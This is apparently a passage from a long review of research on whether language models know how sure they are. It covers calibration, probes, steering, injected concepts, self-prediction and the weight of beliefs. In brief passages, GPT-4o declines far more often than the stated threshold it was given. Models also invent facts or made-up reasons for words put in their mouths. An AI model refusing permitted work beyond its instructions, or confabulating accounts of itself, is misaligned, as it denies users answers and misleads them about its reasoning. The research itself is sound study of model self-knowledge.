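A network that encodes this weight may still be representing only the evidence about the coin. Cases where the network updates differently from an ideal observer are therefore the most informative. Gupta and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B gave about 69 percent of the total weight to the latest toss. After 58 tosses, the next toss should hardly change an ideal observer's prediction, but it can change this network's prediction a great deal. A network that accurately represented itself would encode that large change in advance, while one that represented only the evidence would encode the small one.

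## Does a model represent how sure it is?

Researchers first studied this question through models' outputs. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it rates as 80 percent likely to be right are right. On open questions, the models proposed an answer and then estimated P(True), the probability that it was correct. Their estimates improved when they first saw several of their own attempts. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but with poorer calibration.

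These results show that a model's outputs contain information about its accuracy, but not whether the network has an internal estimate of its own certainty or uses one. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led three 2026 studies that looked for such an estimate.

### Deciding whether to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 obscure factual questions, each with four options. The experiment had four phases:

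1. The models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded log-probability confidence, then showed each model its answer and asked for a rating on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The models could also decline to answer. The prompt warned them that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations towards higher or lower confidence.
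4. The prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts this choice from the confidence c recorded in the first phase:

P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − T)/τ))

T is the implicit threshold, the confidence at which the model declines half the time, and τ sets how gradually the model shifts from declining to answering as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, T was about 77 percent and τ about 20 percentage points, so the model would decline about 73 percent of the time at 57 percent confidence and 27 percent of the time at 97 percent confidence. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia.

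However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Its accuracy was 69.1 percent on the questions it chose to answer, only slightly higher than the 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its log-probability confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. With an AUROC that high, answering only the 43 percent of questions with the highest confidence should give an accuracy of around 90 percent.

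In the third phase, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. Gemma declined 28.2 percent of questions without steering. Adding this vector in the middle layers lowered the rate to 7.0 percent, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5 percent.

This shows that a direction in the residual stream controls whether Gemma declines, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined "high confidence" as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to decline. They also estimate that 67 percent of the steering effect came from a shift in probability from declining to the real answers. But the software always picks the most probable option, so that shift nearly determines the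 outcome by itself.

The fourth phase doesn't have this problem, because it compares the models' choices with confidence measured before declining was possible. Both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence had large effects on GPT-4o. Leaving out a small correction for difficulty, the threshold at which it declined half the time was:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At a confidence of 80 percent, this means GPT-4o starts to decline at 46 percent, whereas a model that followed the instruction exactly would start at 80. GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious, but it still combined the instruction with something like its own confidence. Gemma hardly ever declined under the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

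### Two readings of confidence

Verbal confidence, the rating from the ten-step scale, was worse than log-probability confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But in all four models it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for log-probability confidence. Their explanation is that the network has a richer internal representation of confidence, and that each measure captures only part of it.

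This result alone does not require two kinds of confidence, since two noisy thermometers in the same room also predict its temperature better than one. Probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39 percent of the variation in verbal confidence and 58 percent of the variation in log-probability confidence. If both measures were readings of a single internal quantity with independent noise, their correlation would be about √(0.39 × 0.58), or 0.48. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.35, which suggests that the two measures reflect partly different information, though the difference is modest. Kumaran and colleagues say that their results are consistent with a second-order signal but do not establish one.

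### A rating stored in advance

A model might work out its verbal confidence only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer automatically and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia questions. In the prompts, a line break follows the answer, then comes a request for a confidence rating and a final colon, after which the model writes the rating. The vector at the line break can't depend on the request, because the request comes later.

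Steering at the line break changed the later rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced the confidence rating to its lowest level. Restoring the original vector at the line break brought back part of the confidence. Since that vector might encode only the answer, they also swapped vectors between questions. A vector from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much smaller effects, so the vector must contain information about confidence as well as the answer.

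The researchers blocked attention between tokens to trace how the confidence information travels. Blocking the final colon from attending to the question or answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed about 21 percent. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With a longer prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the colon made no difference, perhaps because the information took other routes through the more than one hundred tokens in between.

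The researchers tested whether the stored information merely repeats log-probabilities by comparing how well each predicts the rating. Six measures based on log-probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in the rating, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent, so at least 28 percentage points of the variation are beyond what those six measures capture. Interventions at the position that produces the first token of the answer had no effect on the rating, which is further evidence that the rating isn't just based on the same signal that produces the answer.

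The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for questions in mathematics and general knowledge. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, confidence information was spread across the reasoning, and disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

### Noticing a mistake

A confidence signal separate from the answer should help a model notice its mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed Gemma each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. Gemma got 75.5 percent right at first and 79.2 percent on the second attempt.

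Gemma endorsed 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. A standard way to summarize such figures is:

d′ = z(share of right answers endorsed) − z(share of wrong answers endorsed)

The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the model endorsed right and wrong answers equally often, d′ would be 0. For Gemma it was 1.67, so the model could detect errors, although it strongly favoured saying yes.

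Log-probabilities predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.83. For wrong answers alone, log-probabilities were no better than chance (0.48), while verbal confidence reached 0.74. But verbal confidence was no better than log-probabilities at predicting whether the answers were actually right (0.74 compared with 0.76).

A probe at the line break after the answer did even better, predicting the verdict with an AUROC of 0.99, so Gemma had in effect reached its verdict before the prompt asked for one. When the researchers corrupted the answer, Gemma's ability to detect errors (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09 in the sample used for this test. Restoring the vector at the line break brought it back to 0.89. But replacing only that vector did not lower d′, because the last token of the answer held the same information.

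When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Verbal confidence and the other behavioural signals could not predict which new answers were right, but the probe did so with an AUROC of 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the behavioural signals. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the network encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix a mistake.

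The effect in Gemma is small. A baseline that used only the words and lengths of questions and answers predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585, though it added nothing beyond the behavioural signals. The probe's ability to identify correctable errors also did not transfer between trivia and a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The signal it detects is therefore a poor candidate for a general belief about what the network can fix, by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity.

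### Whose answer is the model judging?

The stored signal may be a judgement of how well an answer fits a question, regardless of who wrote the answer. A transformer's design makes this likely, because the vector at the line break depends only on the network's parameters and the text so far. It would be the same if a person had typed the same answer under the same label. If the signal is specific to the model's own answers, that can only be because of clues in the text, such as the words "Your answer".

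Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on answers it had not written. For each of 1,929 questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated field. The prompt called each answer "The candidate's answer", and the experiment also included Gemma's own answers. Gemma endorsed 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of the plausible ones, 11 percent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 percent of the unrelated ones. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted which of the clearly wrong answers Gemma would endorse, with an AUROC of 0.84.

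This supports the rival reading. Gemma seems to use the same signal to judge both kinds of answer, and the signal works better on mistakes Gemma didn't make. Gemma could be more lenient towards its own errors without recognising them as its own, because those errors all come from questions it failed to answer correctly. The invented answers covered every question, and Gemma could answer most of them correctly. Similarly, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will both give that answer and endorse it, while someone who knows the capital will easily reject it.

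A fairer test would use identical answers and change only the label. The two experiments come close to this. Gemma endorsed 68 percent of its wrong answers when they were labeled "Your answer" and 59 percent when they were labeled "The candidate's answer". But the second figure comes from a smaller set of questions, so the label may not explain the difference.

Even if the signal doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, it could still depend on what Gemma knows. To test whether it only measured how well Gemma knew the topic, Kumaran and colleagues estimated P(IK) for each question from 20 sampled answers. After they controlled for P(IK), the probe still improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change. They also point out that the probe directions for the verdict and for P(IK) were almost perpendicular. This is weaker evidence, because most pairs of directions in a 5,376-dimensional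 space are nearly perpendicular.

These experiments therefore give good evidence for the third of the five tests, that confidence is partly separate from the answer signal. They don't yet show that the model represents its own state, which is the fourth test, because a general ability to grade answers would produce nearly all of these results.

### Recognizing a name

Some internal signals of knowledge appear before the model gives an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group but not the other.

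The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These edits were about twice the size of the residual stream vector, but the experiment included random features at the same strength for comparison. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's parameters also greatly reduced refusals.

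Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, the version before chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have used an existing signal to teach the model when to refuse. The "unknown" feature also reduced the attention that later layers normally use to retrieve facts about the name.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to answer by default, and features for known names suppress the refusal. This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the facts. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model makes something up.

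The Karpathy example shows that a network can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. A feature for familiar names is a useful clue to what the network itself knows, since a network trained on other texts would recognize other names. But the feature might represent only how well known a person is. Ferrando and colleagues describe their result as possible self-knowledge, but caution that it may be specific to recalling facts and needn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

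### Comparing models fairly

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on whether models can monitor and regulate their own processing, and finds no agreement. Metacognition is hard to measure, and researchers use the word for very different things, from accurate confidence to revising a draft.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, warn that being better at the task itself raises a model's AUROC. When the first-order observer from the earlier example judges whether something moves left or right with a d′ of 1, 69 percent of its answers are correct and the AUROC of its confidence is 0.66. With a d′ of 2, accuracy is 84 percent and the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC rises even though the observer uses the signal equally well in both cases.

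Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′, the value of d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the answers.

In three separate tasks, Servajean and Servajean had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but DeepSeek had the higher AUROC and the greater d′.

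All three models also became more cautious about an answer when told that wrongly giving it would have serious consequences. But a purely first-order system can produce an M-ratio below 1, so the ratings are no evidence that the models have a second signal. Servajean and Servajean take no position on whether the models genuinely monitor themselves.

### Training models to report what they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They scored the reports with the same d′ formula, replacing "endorsed" with "said it knew".

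| Model | Correct answers | Said it knew | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 93% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 51% | 1.02 |

Gemini's reports matched its performance on 91 percent of questions, the highest rate of any model. But a model that answers 93 percent of questions correctly would reach a 93 percent match by always reporting that it knows the answer, which is why Gemini's d′ is comparatively low.

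To train the smaller models, Park and colleagues made many copies of each, with slightly different random changes to its parameters. They scored every copy, moved the original towards the changes that scored best, and repeated this. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for an accurate report, so it could not raise its score by answering wrongly on purpose and then reporting that it did not know. Training raised d′ to between 0.89 and 1.02 in all five models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest 10 percent of the parameter changes produced about three-quarters of the improvement.

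The training also helped with a different form of question, in which Park and colleagues told the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know an answer. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose appropriately between answering and admitting ignorance in 78 percent of cases, up from 60 percent before.

They may still have learned to judge whether a question looks familiar. Park and colleagues therefore taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then used only ordinary trivia to train it to report what it knew. Its d′ for the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The model can't have relied on how well known the events were, because they were made up, and a network that hadn't been taught the answers would have no basis for reporting the same knowledge. Of these results, this one comes closest to passing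 the fourth test. But the teaching also made the wording of the questions familiar, so the model may have recognized them without checking whether it could recall the answers.

A model's stated confidence can also be accurate as a report of how consistently it gives an answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, a stated confidence of 90 percent matches its consistency even though the answer is wrong. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to report this kind of confidence. They rewarded responses whose stated confidence matched the consistency of several sampled answers, and gave more weight to good responses when the model also correctly predicted how faithful its confidence would be. This extra feedback improved results by up to 63 percent over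 standard reinforcement learning, and the training carried over to new tasks.

Faithful confidence is closer to what a self-model requires, because it tracks the model's behaviour rather than the correct answer. But a model could learn to predict its own consistency from how obscure a question looks, without representing any uncertainty as its own.

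## Does a model know its own states better than an outsider could?

A model's report about itself can be accurate because it draws on the model's internal state, or because it matches what any well-informed observer would conclude. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing the model with an outsider that has the same data about the model's behaviour, or by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same.

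### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked each model about the responses it would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

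At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, compared with 36.6 percent when Llama predicted it. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so extra data didn't close the gap. The older GPT-3.5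 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how GPT-4o would answer a hypothetical prompt. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent.

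The advantage disappeared on other tasks. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their response. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent. The training also did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

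Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, computing in a single pass what they would write and then a property of that answer. This is feasible for one word but not for a story. A network that does this has an advantage over outsiders because its own parameters produce the behaviour in question. But it need not represent itself, since it can find the second letter just by completing the sentence about the mountain and reading off the "u". Lindsey therefore prefers to call this self-modelling or self-simulation, and keeps "introspection" for access to internal states.

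### An outsider that closely resembles the model

Llama and GPT-4o differ too much for an entirely fair comparison. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports a test with outsiders much more similar to the model being tested, including versions of the model OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

The researchers gave 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical. They calculated each model's implicit preference from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

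d = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated its explicit preference from the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, its explicit preferences should correlate more strongly with its own d than with the d of a near-copy.

They did not. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and it was no higher within a model than between near-copies. After the researchers controlled for how similar two models' implicit preferences were, being the same model gave no further advantage. A second experiment, about which of two words should come next, had the same result. Some of its texts were nonsense, so the models could not agree simply because they were all right.

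The models answered the grammar questions accurately whichever way the researchers measured the models' preferences, so the models had not misunderstood the task. But the grammar test is also demanding because a sentence's probability is a product over all its tokens, and the network need not store that product anywhere. The word test mostly avoids this difficulty.

These findings don't contradict Binder and colleagues' results, because none of the 21 models was trained to predict itself. A network might have access to its own tendencies but be able to report them only after training. Part of the advantage Binder and colleagues found for self-prediction might also disappear if the predictor it was compared with were a near-copy of the model, which they did not try. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning the ways they tend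 to respond, without explicit training for it. But that ability did not carry over easily between tasks.

### Clues in the text

An outsider may not need to know which model it is judging, because it can infer the internal state from the text the model reads. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, identified this as a problem with an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A model read descriptions of everyday conduct, each labelled according to where the model's own activations fell along some direction. It then labelled new descriptions more accurately than chance.

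The direction might track something obvious that anyone could learn from the labelled examples, such as whether the conduct was wrong. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the token vectors at the network's input, before any layer had processed them, and these probes matched or beat the model. The researchers also fitted a direction after shuffling the right and wrong labels, so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always giving the most common label.

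They reached the same conclusion about a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France is given a text claiming that the capital is Rome. The model has to predict how strongly each belief figures in its own activations. In one version, Gemma 3 27B chose the correct level out of three 48 percent of the time, while a probe that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 percent of the time.

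### Planting a concept

Lindsey avoids this problem by planting a concept in the activations while the text stays the same, so that a reader of the text has no evidence of the change. The experiments used Claude models. To get a vector for a word, Lindsey had the model read "Tell me about" followed by that word, recorded the activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words:

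v(word) = activations(word) − average activations(other words)

In the test prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and asks whether it detects one. Lindsey adds the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply. A trial counts as a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injection before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept. Requiring the report to come first excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

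In one successful trial, the vector came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness and shouting. It also said the thought stood out unnaturally, but Lindsey warns that the model may invent such details.

In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The other seven released models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one. Versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms. Base models gave so many that none had more successes than false alarms.

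The model usually failed to report weak injections. Given the vector for "ocean", it once denied any injection and added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Given the vector for "amphitheaters", it denied an injection, used the word in an odd place and then corrected itself. Very strong injections made it ramble about the concept or write nonsense.

Lindsey tested some simple explanations, and they failed. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they had not created a general tendency to agree. The model might also have reported an injection just to talk about the concept. To test this, Lindsey told it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and its success rate was still 18 percent. The explanation in the prompt mattered much more. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing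 anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

### A word put in the model's mouth

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model replied that the word was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, adding the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced answer. The model accepted the word as its own more often and invented reasons for choosing it. A vector for another word had a weaker effect, and adding the "bread" vector after the forced answer did not make the model more likely to accept the word. The model must therefore have compared the word with activations from before the answer, not just reread the conversation. The effect was again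 largest in Opus 4 and 4.1. However, adding the vector worked best a little over halfway through the network, so this ability probably depends on different parts of the network from the first.

As with Gemma's verdicts on its answers, the vectors stored for a given text are the same whoever wrote it. The model can therefore disown a word only if it was unlikely to write that word, by checking the word against an earlier expectation. This check uses an internal state that the text doesn't show, but it tests how expected the word was and doesn't rely on a memory of having written it.

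### Knowing that something is odd

According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue in a 2026 paper that models in the injection experiment detect an anomaly but cannot identify the injected concept. Some of Lindsey's own results also suggest this. Opus 4.1 reported injections about as often when Lindsey subtracted a concept vector instead of adding it, but the words it named after subtraction had no apparent pattern. Random vectors also led it to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger.

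Lindsey's main success rate counts a trial only if the model names the right concept. But a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway, so the evidence for introspection is the model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. A general mechanism for detecting unusual activations might be enough to produce that answer.

Singh and colleagues tested this possibility in four open models. In Lindsey's trials, a model's activations are unusual exactly when someone has injected a vector, so a correct answer can't show whether the model detected the injection or only the unusual activations. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and no one alters its activations directly. The models often reported these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. The researchers could not run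 the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might do better.

Even a perfect score would not satisfy them, because a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a vector passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and directly caused by the state it described, but the program would not represent that state as its own. They want evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the ordinary processing, similar to the second-order system described by Fleming and Daw.

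### How a model reports an injection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of the network produce such reports. The prompt lists ten labeled tokens. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model must answer with the affected token's label or "none". They score only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot infer the answer from text it has already written.

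These are the results when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in order:

| Model | Correct position | Correct position, random vectors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 48% | 1% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 7% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84% | 0% | 7% |

The results varied greatly with the labels. When the digits were in random order, Llama found the correct position in 36 percent of trials, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten positions. It also gave false alarms on 87 percent of the unaltered prompts.

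Zou and colleagues found that two groups of attention heads account for most of the model's ability to report the position of an injection. The 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, 3 to 4 percent of all heads, influence whether the model reports a position at all. In a later layer, one or two "router heads" influence which position it reports. When the researchers patched in gate-head outputs from an unaltered run, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. When they combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

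According to Zou and colleagues, an earlier study by Macar and colleagues also found two stages. Early features carry evidence of an injection and suppress later features that produce the default answer, "no".

The table contains Zou and colleagues' reply to the anomaly critique. Random vectors of the same size led to no more reports than unaltered activations did, which rules out a mechanism that responds to any disturbance above a certain size. However, they chose their 300 concepts from the vocabulary because the models located them well on other prompts, and they didn't select the random vectors this way. A fair comparison would also use unselected concepts. As Lindsey suggests, an anomaly detector could also respond to some kinds of anomaly and miss others.

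The injections were also very strong. In Llama and Gemma, the vector was five or six times as large as the activations it changed, and the researchers added it right after the first layer. That is more like a bizarre input than a passing thought, although replacing a listed token with the concept word rarely led to a correct report.

Zou and colleagues also answer that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They accept that their evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, a metacognitive representation, is indirect. They argue that information about the position is not enough to produce a report, so the model doesn't translate the disturbance straight into an answer. But a burglar alarm may also use one circuit to sound the bell and another to show which window is open. The two groups of heads explain how the model produces the report,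 but they don't show that the network represents the disturbance as its own.

Part of this dispute is over the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticize define it functionally, by what a system can do, but object to the stronger meaning the word suggests. Under the functional definition, experiments with planted concepts provide the clearest evidence so far that a model's report can depend on an internal state that the text doesn't reveal.

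### Avoiding an answer one can't see

Planting a vector in a model creates a situation that does not occur in ordinary use. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead used games inspired by research on animals to test whether models act on information about themselves. The study covered 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. A model that can anticipate what it would say can avoid saying it again. Since any change of wording may alter an answer, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been lost. The score is:

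(changes when told "wrong" − changes when told "lost") / (100% − changes when told "lost")

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 percent in the game, its score is 30/80, or 0.375. A model with perfect foresight would score 1. Many models scored above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

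A model could also get a positive score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy in the 12 models where this was possible. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies could explain. In an earlier report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it moved to its original second choice 57 percent of the time on science questions and 71 percent on factual ones. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would give 33 percent.

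Ackerman also found that models were more likely to change an answer if they had been unsure of it at first, in every model where this could be measured. This fits poorly with foresight, because a model that anticipates its answers should most easily avoid the ones it is confident in. Perhaps the word "incorrect" weakens whichever option is ahead, enough to reverse a close decision but not a clear one. The network would then be using information about its leading answer without predicting anything about itself.

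### Access to content and access to uncertainty

Most of these experiments concern content, such as which word a model would write, which concept someone has planted in it, or which answer to avoid. A model could have some access to all of these without representing how sure it is.

Ackerman's other test, the Delegate Game, is about confidence, but the model never has to state its confidence. For each question, the model either answers or passes the question to a teammate whose record it has seen, and tries to maximize the team's score. Ackerman controlled for clues such as topic, question length and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer. With these controls, models delegated somewhat more often on questions they had originally answered wrong, with a correlation of at most 0.3. The correlation between delegating and the spread of the model's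 original answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5.

The models used this information badly. Clues about difficulty often influenced their choices as much as their own uncertainty did, and nearly 30 percent of the clues that predicted delegation were misleading. Some models, for instance, were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

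The game doesn't include an outsider, so it can't show that a model knows its own uncertainty better than a similar model would. Binder and colleagues note that Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022, with models at the level of GPT-3, by comparing how well a model predicts what it knows with how well another model trained on the same task does. The results were mixed but generally positive.

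Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict their own answers, using only the most likely answer to each prompt, then checked whether the predictions reflected the less likely answers too. For example, if a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict a 70 percent chance that the second character is "a". On a task of this kind, training on its own behaviour reduced the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

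This is privileged access to a distribution, but self-simulation could explain it too. If the network computes probabilities for "cat", "bear" and "bat" and then adds up the probabilities of words that share a second letter, the result will reflect its uncertainty without any part of the network representing it as uncertainty.

A more direct test would combine two existing methods. Kumaran and colleagues showed that steering can raise or lower Gemma's confidence. Researchers could change its confidence this way while keeping the question and answer fixed, then ask the model whether it has become more or less sure. To pass, the model would have to report the direction of the change before the change showed in its wording, and distinguish it from an unrelated injection of the same strength.

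## Does a model keep track of how its beliefs should change?

Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another twenty times in forty. An observer with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. One more head from each coin raises the first probability to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction the content of a belief. The belief's weight is the number of new observations the prediction counts for. For an ideal observer, this equals the amount of evidence behind the prediction. Most experiments on coins and language models compare only predictions, so they reveal little about weight.

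### Measuring the weight of a belief

To measure weight, Li, Wu and colleagues first gave models evidence that a coin had landed heads in a proportion π of its tosses. They then added m new tosses, of which a proportion κ were heads, and fitted this formula to the revised predictions:

revised prediction = c + aπ + Sκ

The slope a measures how much of the old belief survives, and S measures how strongly the model responds to the new tosses. The weight is:

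w = m × a/S

An ideal observer who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64. (The weights of 6 and 60 in the earlier coin example also counted the prior's two imaginary tosses, which here are part of c.) If a model states every probability too close to one half, both slopes shrink by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

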